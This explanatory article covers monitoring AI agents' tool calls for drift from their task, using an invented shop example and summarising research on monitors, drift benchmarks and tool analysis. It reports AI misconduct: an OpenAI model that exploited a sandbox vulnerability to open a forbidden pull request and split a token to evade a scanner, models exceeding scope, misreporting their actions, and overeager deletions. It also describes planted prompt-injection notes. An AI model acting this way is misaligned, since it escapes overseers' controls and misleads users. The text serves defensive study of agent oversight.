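# Checking an AI agent's tool calls for drift from its task, and correcting the agent through tool results

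## How an agent calls tools, and where its calls can be checked

A language model on its own produces only text. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, calling tools and reading their results. A tool can be any ordinary piece of software, such as a database query, a web search or a function that sends email. Two research systems of the early 2020s established this design. ReAct mixed a model's written reasoning with tool use, and Toolformer showed that a model could teach itself to call software interfaces. Companies now run such agents on live databases, file systems and cloud services. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) note in *AEGIS* that most of the agent software in use executes a model's tool calls with little or no checking first.

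An agent with tools can drift, meaning that its actions depart from its assigned task without the task-giver's authorisation. One remedy is a monitor, a component that examines tool calls and decides whether to allow them, block them, correct the agent or ask a person. A correction is text that the monitor places where the agent will read it, to change what the agent does next. Where a monitor can be placed, and how much it can prevent from there, depends on how the agent's loop works.

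### One task through the loop

In an invented example, a support worker at an online shop tells an agent to correct the delivery address on order 4417 and gives it the new address. The agent has four tools: `get_order`, `update_address`, `issue_refund` and `send_message`.

The model never touches the shop's systems directly. Around it runs the harness, ordinary software that runs the model's tool calls and assembles what the model reads. The harness begins by putting together the context, which is all the text in front of the model when it starts to write: the task, some standing instructions from the shop, and a description of each tool with the arguments it takes. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments:

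```
name:       get_order
arguments:  { "order_id": "4417" }
```

At this point nothing has happened in the shop. The call is a piece of text in an agreed format, and the model has no means of running it. The harness reads the name, finds the matching function, runs it with those arguments and gets back the order record: the customer's name, the goods, the old address, the shipping status. It adds this record to the context as a tool result and runs the model again on the longer text. The model now has what it needs for the second call:

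```
name:       update_address
arguments:  { "order_id": "4417",
              "address": "12 Mill Lane, Leeds" }
```

The harness runs this call too and adds a short result confirming the change. On the next pass, the model tells the support worker in plain text that the address is now correct. This message contains no call, so the harness ends the loop. The trajectory is the full record of the run, with the task, the calls and the results in order.

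Now suppose the order record also shows that the parcel is a week late. The model might follow `update_address` with a call to `issue_refund` for the delivery charge. The call is well formed, has the right order number and might please the customer, but the support worker asked only for a new address, and the shop is now paying out money.

### Two places to step in

The agent acts on the shop and learns about it only through the harness, so developers can add checks there without changing the model. Each tool call has two hooks, which are points in the harness where extra code can run. The first comes after the model writes the call and before the harness runs it. The second comes after the tool runs and before the model reads the result.

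Only the first hook is early enough to stop the refund. Many companies already use logging services that record what their agents do, but a log entry about a refund arrives after the money has gone. Yuan and colleagues therefore designed their system, Aegis, to check calls before they run. It intercepts the model's output, extracts the tool name and arguments, sends them to a separate checking service and holds the call until the service responds. Across 1,000 calls on a local installation, they measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to write its next step. The check is fast because Aegis matches text against fixed patterns and rules. A monitor that is itself a language model adds another model's running time to each call it examines.

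The second hook matters most for calls that only read data. Running `get_order` changes nothing in the shop, but the returned record might contain a delivery note in which a stranger has written instructions for the agent. A monitor at the second hook can remove the note or add a warning before the model reads the record. The hook is also useful for logging. Strands Agents' *Steering*, the documentation for one part of a software kit for building agents, describes a ledger that logs each call's name, arguments, timing, status and result without changing the result. The monitor receives the ledger at the first hook of the next call, so it can react to patterns across calls, such as the same tool failing three times in a row.

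Both hooks cover only what goes through the harness. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis does not protect a tool or service that somebody reaches by another route. This is less of a problem for the shop's agent, with its four narrow tools, than for an agent that can run arbitrary commands on a computer. A single permitted command might start a program that contacts the refund service directly, and the hook could check only the text of the command.

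### The monitor's four decisions

The documentation for Strands Agents and the paper on Aegis use different words for what a monitor may do, and neither has quite the full set in one place. Put together they come to four decisions, here at the first hook:

| Decision | What happens to the call | What the agent reads next | Strands Agents | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The harness runs it | The tool's own result | proceed | allow |
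| Block | It does not run | A refusal | deny | block |
| Correct | It does not run | Guidance on what to do instead | guide | (none) |
| Ask a person | It waits | Depends on the person's answer | confirm | pending |

Blocking and correcting both stop the refund, but they leave the agent with different information. In a demonstration of Aegis, an agent that received a block in place of its query results told the user that the system had rejected the request, and did nothing more. That is a good outcome if the request was an attack, but a poor one if the agent made a mistake during a legitimate task, because a bare refusal doesn't indicate what to do instead. For the refund, a correction might tell the agent that the task covers only the delivery address and that it should finish by confirming the change.

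In an example from the Strands Agents documentation, an agent has to send an urgent email. A short piece of code cancels the call if the message contains the word "URGENT" or a run of exclamation marks, and returns an instruction to rewrite the email in a calmer tone. The agent writes a new call, which passes the same check, and the harness sends the email. The monitor therefore doesn't have to trust the agent's next attempt after a correction. Each correction adds at least one more pass through the loop, though, and an agent that keeps proposing bad calls could go round many times. These steering monitors can let a call through, redirect the agent or call in a person, but they can't return "deny", which is available in the wider Strands framework.

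Asking a person is the slow option. Aegis freezes the agent while it waits, checks for an answer every two seconds and keeps the request open for five minutes. The reviewer sees the tool name, the full arguments and the reasons for suspicion, then allows or blocks the call. This seems proportionate for a refund of several hundred pounds, but if the monitor asked about every `get_order` call, it would be quicker for the support worker to change the address herself.

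At the second hook, the call has already run, so the monitor has fewer choices. It can pass the result on, withhold it, hold it for a person to review, or attach a correction to it.

### Why a check on a running agent can be "static"

Programmers call an analysis static when it examines something without running it, and dynamic when it runs the thing and observes what happens. Static analysis usually means reading a program's source code before the program starts, but it can also be done at runtime, on a tool call that has not yet run. When the monitor examines the refund call, the agent is in the middle of its task, but the call itself is still only text. A static check examines a proposed call and the record so far without running the call.

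Such a check can use the actual values in the call. It can compare the order number in `update_address` with the one in the task and catch a slip from 4417 to 4471, or find that `issue_refund` is not on a list of tools the task allows. But it has to infer the call's effect from the text, and the inference can be wrong. Yuan and colleagues ran Aegis on 500 harmless calls, and it flagged six. All six were legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which is also common in database attacks.

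Static analysis in the older sense can also be used on agents, though for a different purpose. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents AgentSecGraph, a program that reads an agent's source code and looks for operations that could do harm, such as running commands, writing files or contacting other services. Finding these operations is easier than determining whether the agent can influence them. Cui gives the example of three tools that a search for dangerous operations would treat alike, because all three contain the same command-running operation. In the first, whatever the agent supplies goes into the command. In the second, the code overwrites the agent's input with a fixed value before the command runs. In the third, the agent's input reaches the command only if it is on a list of permitted values.

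AgentSecGraph tells them apart by working backwards. It starts from the values an operation uses and follows the assignments in the code until it reaches an input the agent controls or a constant that breaks the chain. It also records any safeguard along the way, such as a list of permitted values or an authentication check. Cui ran it on 67 collections of real agent code, and in 50.8 minutes it listed 23,866 candidate operations. It found evidence that an outside or agent-supplied value could reach the operation in 41% of them, and a possible safeguard in 13%. These percentages don't measure how many operations are vulnerable. Cui separately assembled a reference set of 22 behaviours with evidence from reproducing them. Of these, 20 were guarded well enough under the conditions he tested, one was a confirmed vulnerability, and one was still awaiting disclosure.

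For the shop, an analysis of this kind could show before launch that the agent can reach `issue_refund`, that the agent chooses the amount, and that no code limits it. The shop might then add a limit or remove the tool. But the source code is the same whether the support worker asks for a new address or for a refund, so reading it can't show whether a particular refund belongs to a particular task. Cui also notes that AgentSecGraph does not infer what permissions the agent will have once it is deployed, and that finding a safeguard in the code does not prove that the safeguard works.

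The dynamic alternative is to run the call in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and observe its effects. The shop could run `update_address` on a copy of its database and compare the records before and after. This would expose faults that reading the call can't, such as the function changing the address on every open order the customer has. But somebody must build the copy and keep it matched to the real system, and some effects are hard to reproduce. A sandbox can show that `send_message` would send a message, but not how the customer would respond. ToolEmu, a research system that Yuan and colleagues cite, avoids building the copy by using a language model to simulate the tools. No real tool runs, so the effects it reports are the model's guesses.

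### Measuring success

Researchers also test agents and monitors in sandboxes, and four public test sets come up repeatedly. Tau-bench has the agent serve customers of an invented shop or airline, with a language model playing the customer, and mainly checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Its successor, tau²-bench, adds a telephone company whose customers also have tools to use. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects and grades the agent's repairs by running each project's tests. AgentDojo plants hostile instructions in tool results and measures both whether the agent finishes its task and whether the attack succeeds. Some results are reported as Pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of five separate attempts. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task would score about 33% (0.8⁵), while one that always solves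 the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest would score 80%. Both have the same average success rate, but the second is much easier to rely on.

### A model held back over its scope

Model developers now treat staying within a task as a condition of release. On 28 September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal story that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In the Journal's full story, which appeared in Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. One was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization": the model pressed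 on with tasks without asking the user for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe. The other was honesty about which actions it had and hadn't taken.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the predecessor, describes a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Neither Reuters nor Mint gives a figure for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same test, so the size of the decline is unclear. But it appears that a new version of a model can be more likely to exceed its scope even as its abilities improve, which is a reason to have a check in the harness that doesn't depend on the model.

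In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's safety document, which the commentator Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want of it, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This matters for where to put a monitor, because an agent's report can leave out something that its tool calls show. If the shop's agent pays a refund and then tells the support worker only about the address, the one-sentence summary she reads will look fine, but the harness will still have a record of the refund call.

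Jain also said that OpenAI has to find "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness", where laziness is a model's habit of giving up when it runs into difficulty. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but worse at staying within scope. A monitor outside the model faces a similar trade-off. If it cancelled every call except `update_address`, it would stop the refund, but it would also stop `get_order`, which the agent needs to check that it is changing the right order.

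## What counts as drift from a task

An agent drifts when it departs from its assigned task without the task-giver's authorisation. The assigned task includes whatever the request plainly implies, so looking up the order isn't drift, even though the support worker never asked for it. The task-giver can also authorise more along the way, for example by answering a question. An unauthorised departure is drift whatever its motive and whether or not it does harm, so the refund for the late parcel counts even if it was meant kindly.

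*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) divides a task's boundary into four parts: the data the agent may read, the tools it may use, the scope of what it may set out to do, and how long it may continue. In the shop, reading the customer's other orders would cross the data boundary, and calling `issue_refund` would cross the tool boundary. Correcting the address on a second order would exceed the scope, and checking on the parcel again the next morning would exceed the time limit. Under the paper's definition, a run has drifted if even one action crosses the boundary, as long as the agent was pursuing the user's goal and no attacker was directing it.

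### Faults that look like drift

Several other things can go wrong in a run, and one thing that looks wrong is fine:

| What happens | A call in the address task | Is it drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | `issue_refund` for the delivery charge, because the parcel is late | Yes. Nobody authorised a payment |
| Malformed or hallucinated call | `change_address`, a tool the shop doesn't have | No. The agent is attempting the right task with a call that can't run |
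| Unproductive loop | `get_order` for the fifth time, with the same record each time | No. The call is on task but achieves nothing |
| Hijack | `send_message` with the customer's details to a stranger, as a planted delivery note instructed | It departs from the task, but an outsider caused it |
| Legitimate replanning | `get_order` for the second time, after `update_address` failed because a colleague had just edited the order | No. The agent is taking a new route to the same end |

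The loop and the replanning consist of the same call with the same arguments, so a monitor can tell them apart only from what came before. A hijack can also produce the same refund call as drift. The difference between a hijack and drift still matters when correcting the agent, because a reminder of the task may be enough for an agent that overreached by itself, but it leaves a planted instruction in the context, where the agent can read it again.

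*Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify such faults in about 43,000 trajectories from coding agents at Meta. Agents failed to follow instructions in 16% of the trajectories and made unrequested changes in 7%. Tool-call failures appeared in 14% and loops in 5%. The 16% figure probably overstates drift, because the category also includes answers that explain too much or leave out a detail. The faults seem to be separate, since Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13% against 19%) but got stuck in loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%).

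### What to measure a call against

To find a departure, a monitor needs something to compare the call with. Suppose the agent has changed the address and now calls `send_message` to tell the customer. Five reference points are available, and they disagree:

| Reference point | What it contains in the shop | Is the message drift? |
|---|---|---|
| The task's wording | "Correct the delivery address on order 4417" | Yes, on a strict reading |
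| A declared scope, fixed before the run | `get_order` and `update_address`, on order 4417 only | Yes |
| The agent's plan | Look up the order, change the address, tell the customer | No |
| A written procedure | Staff must tell the customer about every address change, to guard against fraud | No, and leaving it out would be |
| A record of normal runs | Nearly all earlier address corrections end with a message | No |

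The most likely fault here is in the declared scope, which somebody wrote without checking the shop's fraud rules. The other reference points have weaknesses too. The task's wording is short and leaves out most details. The agent writes its own plan, so the plan may include the refund from the start. A procedure covers the usual case and may not suit this one.

The runs recorded as normal may themselves include drift. For the three models that drifted most in the tests by Cao and colleagues, a task that led to drift at least once did so in about 83 to 86% of attempts. A monitor that learned from those runs would treat the drift as normal.

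Existing monitors also use different references. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes one that compares a finished run with a standing profile of the agent, covering its purpose, authorised workflows and limits. AlignmentCheck, which the paper discusses for comparison, uses the user's original request. A standing profile of the shop's agent would presumably allow refunds, since some customers are owed them, so a monitor using that profile might pass the refund on order 4417. The original request would be the better reference for that call.

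### A case from OpenAI

The same kind of disagreement arose in a real run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions ask entrants to submit a pull request, a proposed change to the public code on GitHub, and the model followed the contest's instructions instead. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then opened the pull request.

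The submission followed the contest's written procedure but drifted from what the user asked for. The user's wording should have prevailed because it included the word "only". Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and went on to use it.

In another run, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server behind an evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them at runtime. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome. The company paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can stop the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some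 of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity, though it gives no figures for either finding.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember kept them following instructions for longer. An agent may therefore understand its task at the start and still drift later.

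### Measuring drift over a long run

The first measure of drift came from a simulated stock market. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made an agent the portfolio manager of an invented firm and gave it a goal in its standing instructions, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it held. Some stocks served the assigned goal and the rest a competing one, such as profit, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was following.

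The researchers then tried to pull the agent away in two ways. In the first, the agent received news articles and emails that argued for the competing goal but never directly told it to switch. In the second, its instructions told it to pursue profit for a while as a stepping stone, and to return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. They compared each run with a baseline in which the agent had only its assigned goal, and computed two scores:

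```
drift through action   = share of budget put into the right stocks, baseline run
                         − the same share, test run

drift through inaction = share of final portfolio in the wrong stocks, test run
                         − the same share, baseline run
```

Negative results count as zero, and the maximum score is 1. If the agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, it would score 0.2 for drift through action. The inaction score applies only to runs with a temporary goal, where the agent has to sell what it bought earlier.

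Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and all four drifted in some setting. With a plain statement of the goal, action scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agent that this was its only goal reduced drift significantly in every case. The agents had more trouble dropping the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for action in 240 runs.

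Scores for inaction were consistently higher than scores for action. Agents went back to buying the right stocks but kept the wrong ones. The equivalent in the shop would be an agent that stops issuing refunds but doesn't reverse one it issued by mistake. This is hard for a monitor in the harness to catch, because a hook runs only when the agent makes a call, and the fault here is a call the agent never makes.

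Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Filling the context with an equal length of meaningless text produced much less drift, so distance from the instructions doesn't seem to explain it. Replacing the agent's own earlier turns with nonsense produced more, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of what they have already done. Most of the correlations behind this second result were not statistically significant, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

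These models are now old, and the researchers advise against using the test to compare later ones, since the best agent scored close to zero. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model except GPT-4o mini, which they kept for comparison, stayed at or near zero under pressure for 30 steps. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In a second simulation, where the agent decided the order of a hospital queue, most models recovered. It seems that a record of another agent's drift can make a model drift when it otherwise wouldn't, but how strongly depends on the setting.

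Drift on these measures can also be the more humane choice. The assigned goal in the hospital was to put insured patients first, so an agent that sorted by medical need would count as drifting. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, saw something similar when they told GPT-5 mini to skip a security check for the sake of speed and placed comments in the code that argued for security. By the ninth of twelve requests, the model was breaking the instruction in all ten runs. When the instruction favoured security and the comments argued for speed, it showed little drift. The value of a monitor that enforces the task therefore depends on the task. In the first case, it would push the agent back towards the less secure code.

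### When information stops having an effect

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, describe how agents can go wrong without any pressure, through what they call behavioural state decay. Facts and requirements that should shape the agent's next decision stop influencing it, even though they may still be in the agent's context. In one test conversation, an airline customer claimed to have Gold status. A tool result showed that he was a regular member, but the agent relied on his claim and paid him compensation. State decay can cause drift, as it did here. It can also make an agent retry a command that has already failed, which wastes time but is still within the task.

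The proposed remedy is a second language model, the memory agent, which reads the task and the last eight messages at every step. It keeps notes in three parts: a private summary of progress, stable facts such as requirements and file locations, and a log of what the agent has tried and what happened. After updating the notes, it either adds a short reminder to what the agent reads next or adds nothing. In the airline case, it reminded the agent to rely on verified records.

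Success rates changed with Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer.

| Test set | Agent | Alone | With memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| Tau²-bench (278 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
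| Tau²-bench (278 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Wu and colleagues infer decay from the fact that reminders help, rather than measuring it directly. The larger gains may instead have come from having a stronger model monitor a weaker one. When Opus 4.6 assisted itself on Terminal-Bench, the gain was two tasks out of 85. In a separate comparison on tau²-bench, Sonnet 4.5 reached 61.2% with the full system and 60.8% with reminders from a memory agent that kept no notes. The notes appeared to matter for the 50 airline tasks, where success rose from 68% to 78% with them and fell to 62% without. So there is fairly good evidence that timely reminders help, but weaker evidence that they work by reversing decay.

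### Hard cases

An unmentioned but necessary sub-step, such as `get_order`, is usually easy to judge as part of the task, because the task implies it. But some necessary steps still need the user's approval. Suppose the shop's system locks an order at dispatch, and the only way to change the address is to refund the order and place it again. The refund is now necessary, but the support worker may not want the address changed that way, so the agent should ask first. Cao and colleagues call this an "implicit red line", a high-risk action that a reasonable professional would confirm first, even though nobody has forbidden it.

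Agents also take steps they don't need. Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. In 86% of the tasks they analysed, at least one run succeeded without going beyond what was permitted. The permitted route may not have been feasible in every task, since a human auditor judged it feasible in only 70% of the 20 tasks they examined.

Researchers disagree about whether exploratory reading counts as drift. Suppose the agent opens the customer's last ten orders to see which address she normally uses. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, count an unauthorised action as out of scope only if it changes something or reads from a list of sensitive places, such as stored passwords. By that rule, opening the ten orders is probably in scope. *AgentTether* (2026), a monitoring system, is also lenient. It applies its strictest threshold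 to destructive actions and its loosest to gathering information, and it averages over recent steps so that one exploratory call doesn't trigger it. By contrast, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) treats reading someone's bank activity to help with a trip budget as overreach.

Cao and colleagues also take the strict view, and the most common kind of drift they found was accessing unneeded data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 crossed the data boundary in 45% of runs, and the other three models each did so in 13 to 15%. Every task included a planted temptation, much like the late parcel in the order record, so these rates are weak evidence of how often agents drift in ordinary use. The strict view seems right when the data belongs to someone else. The customer loses some privacy when the agent reads her old orders, even if nothing in the shop changes.

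When a task is vague, it can be unclear whether there is a boundary to cross. "Sort out order 4417" might or might not include a refund. Qu and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code pairs of requests that were identical except for a block of text stating what the user permitted. The agent went out of scope in 17.1% of runs without the block and in none with it. In one scenario, a casual request to tidy a folder led the agent to delete the only copy of a company's live passwords, which almost anyone would call drift.

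In other cases, an agent appears to drift because the request was unclear. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini scored as drifting when its instructions didn't make clear that its budget included stocks it already held, but no longer did once the instructions made this clear. When a task is vague, it makes sense for the agent to ask what the user wants, and to interpret the request narrowly where an action is hard to undo. In Qu and colleagues' tests, OpenHands, an agent product that asks before continuing, went out of scope in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7% for three more permissive products.

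The task can also change while the agent is working on it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, gave eight recent models tasks in two forms. The models fully solved 58 to 64% of the tasks when the final version arrived in one message, but only 18 to 26% when they had to infer it from a conversation full of revisions and withdrawn requests. Equally long conversations without any changes lowered performance only slightly, so length wasn't the main problem. Most of these tasks ended in a written answer, and in a smaller test with live tools, only partial-credit scores fell.

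A call that sets the address to 12 Mill Lane is correct until the support worker writes "sorry, make that 5 Park Row", and is drift after that. A monitor that still compares calls with her first message would allow the old address and block the new one. It has to update the task it checks against when she writes again, but not when a delivery note in the order record contains the same request.

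## Checks on a single call: its name, arguments and effects

The simplest check on a tool call uses only the tool's name. Arbiter, a gateway that passes calls from agents to tools, works this way. It handles tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. *Drift Detection*, a page of Arbiter's documentation, lists four classes of call, based on words in the tool's name: reading data, writing it, deleting it and administering the system. In the source code, a name that contains "read", "get", "list", "search", "view" or "describe" counts as a read, so `get_order` is a read.

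### Matching the class to the task

Arbiter also sorts each session's task by looking for keywords in its declared intent, a short text that serves as the session's scope. Words such as "read" or "search" allow only reads. Words such as "update" or "edit" allow reads and writes, and words such as "manage" or "delete" allow everything. If the intent contains words from several lists, Arbiter applies the most permissive one. If it contains none, Arbiter doesn't compare the calls with the intent.

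Suppose the shop uses the support worker's request as the intent, and Arbiter counts a refund as a write. The result then depends on how she words the request:

| Request | Class allowed | `get_order` | `update_address` | `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct the delivery address on order 4417" | No keyword found | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| "Update the delivery address on order 4417" | Read and write | Passes | Passes | Passes |
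| "Get the delivery address on order 4417" | Read only | Passes | Mismatch | Mismatch |

"Correct" isn't on any of the default lists, so with the original request the check never runs. The shop could add the word, but the refund would still pass, because a refund and an address change are both writes.

A list of permitted tools works better here. Arbiter applies one before it compares classes, and if the list contains only `get_order` and `update_address`, the refund doesn't run. Comparing classes is more useful when the list is broader than the task, for example when an agent that normally edits orders only needs to look one up. By default, Arbiter logs a mismatch and lets the call through, so operators can see how often the check is wrong before they let it block anything. After five mismatches, Arbiter lowers the agent's trust level, and only a person can raise it again.

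The comparison fails when a tool's name is misleading. Arbiter's *Security Model* gives the example of a tool called `read_backup` that deletes data. Arbiter would class it as a read. If the shop's developers had called their refund tool `get_refund`, Arbiter would class that as a read too, and allow it even in a session limited to reads. The developers could have chosen that name innocently, since "get a refund" is ordinary English. Arbiter's *Why MCP Tool Calls Need a Firewall* says that the check is meant to catch unintentional drift, not deliberate evasion.

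Tools can also carry labels from their developers. MCP has four, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to call twice with the same arguments, and whether it interacts with the outside world. For instance, setting the same address twice does no harm, but a second `issue_refund` might pay the customer twice. Under the standard, a monitor should assume the worst about a tool without labels. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, calls the labels hints, because a server can label a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. For anything that needs a guarantee, the project recommends firm controls such as sandboxing or limits on network access.

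The shop can probably trust the labels on tools it wrote itself. With other people's tools, carelessness alone may make a description wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examined tools whose descriptions didn't match their code and found that undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the mismatches.

### Rules for arguments

A more demanding check reads the arguments. Tools usually come with a schema, a formal description of the arguments that a call must have. The schema for `update_address` might be:

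```
order_id   required   four digits
address    required   text, at most 200 characters
(no other arguments allowed)
```

A call without an order number fails this check, and so does one with "latest" in place of the number. Rules on values can be stricter than the schema. For this task, the shop could require `order_id` to be 4417, which would block a mistaken 4471 that the schema allows.

Aegis holds each call for about eight milliseconds while checking it, and examines the arguments in three steps. It first extracts all the text, including text in lists and records nested up to 32 levels deep. It then compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as database commands hidden in a search term or file paths that lead out of the permitted folder. Finally, it checks the call against the company's own rules, which it stores as schemas. Aegis gives more weight to the content of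 the arguments than to the tool's name, so an attacker gains little by giving a dangerous tool a harmless name.

Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks, and it blocked all of them before they ran. The result is good, but the test was small. The researchers built the attacks from documented techniques, the same ones that Aegis's patterns describe. Database attacks and hostile instructions made up 22 of the 48, only two attacks tried to send data out, and none tested the pattern for leaked personal data. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, a system that misses 6% of such attacks would still block all 48 about one time in twenty. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new kinds of attack.

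The false-alarm rate, six in 500 harmless calls, is also a problem because agents make many calls. If the alarms were spread evenly, about 45% of 50-call runs would trigger at least one. But all six came from one kind of database query, so an agent that writes such queries would probably trigger more, and the shop's agent, which supplies only order numbers and addresses, would trigger fewer.

None of the 22 patterns seems likely to stop the refund, because an order number and a small sum don't look like an attack. The shop would have to write its own rule, such as requiring a person's approval for any refund above £20.

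A rule that checks an argument can fail unnoticed if it uses the wrong name, such as `amount` when the tool's argument is named `refund_amount`. If the rule forbids certain values, it never fires because the argument it reads is missing, and the call goes through. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a system for turning written policies into rules on tool calls, describes this fault in a set of rules for AgentDojo. To catch such errors, the system compares each candidate rule with the tools' schemas before using it. This comparison repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. It takes milliseconds because it matches names without consulting the policy again. It therefore can't detect a rule that names the right argument but misstates the policy, such as one that sets a refund limit of £200 instead of £20.

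### What the tool's code could do

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes analysing a tool's own code instead of its name, labels or schema, which describe the tool from the outside. Before the agent starts work, the analysis produces a summary of the tool's effects, which are its interactions with the world around it, such as writing a file or sending data over a network. When the agent calls the tool, a policy engine on the user's side compares the summary with what the user permits in that situation.

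In the main example, a tool is described as writing text to a file, but its code also sends the size of the text to a service that collects usage statistics. The analysis finds both effects, so the engine can refuse the tool when a programmer is working on confidential code. The analysis would also find that a tool called `get_refund` contacts the payment service.

The analysis has to consider everything the code could do, which makes it too strict for some safe calls. A programmer may want the agent to write only inside the project folder, but the agent supplies the file's path when it calls the tool. The analysis can't rule out a write outside the folder, so the engine has to refuse the call even if the actual path is inside it.

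Adam and colleagues add sandboxes to prevent this over-blocking. Most are thin wrappers around single operations, such as one file write, rather than isolated copies of a whole system. The wrapper checks the actual path just before the write and stops the write if the policy for that request doesn't allow it. The tool's developers have to insert the wrappers and could forget one or give it the wrong settings, so a second pass over the code checks that every effect has a wrapper and that nothing in the code alters the settings.

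The researchers compared four arrangements by replaying recorded sessions of a coding agent. They used three scenarios, each with an intended and a harmful version. In one, the agent copied a settings file into a project and then published the project on GitHub, which was harmful only if the file contained a secret key.

| Protection | Harmful versions stopped | Intended versions allowed |
|---|---|---|
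| None | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis with wrappers | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three scenarios are enough to show that the combination can work, but they give little idea of how often it would. The researchers supplied the correct policy for every request and had added the hidden statistics to the tool themselves. The tools were written in Rust, whose strict rules make this kind of analysis more reliable than in Python or JavaScript.

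A bigger problem for the shop is that the analysis can't cover databases and web services. It could establish that `update_address` sends a command to the database, but not whether the command changes one order or all of them. The prototype also controls network access by domain, the part of a web address that identifies the site. This control could block a tool from the payment service entirely, but it couldn't allow a £3 refund and refuse a £300 one.

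### Comparing a call with the current state

A call can also rest on a false assumption about the system it is meant to change. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studied calls in which coding agents refer to files, packages or functions that don't exist. Such calls aren't drift, but they waste time. At least one occurred in 44% of the 4,398 trajectories examined. When an agent recovered, it took a median of three steps.

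Their monitor, StateMirror, lists the conditions that a call takes for granted and looks each one up in the workspace, meaning the files and software that the agent is working with. For a call *a* and a workspace in state *s*, the violated conditions are:

```
H(a, s) = { p in φ(a) : p is false in s }
```

Here φ(a) is the set of conditions the call depends on. StateMirror flags the call if H is not empty. For example, the command `python reproduce.py` works only if the current folder contains `reproduce.py`. StateMirror checks for the file without running the command and, if it is missing, names it in the warning. If StateMirror can't tell whether a condition holds, it assumes that it does.

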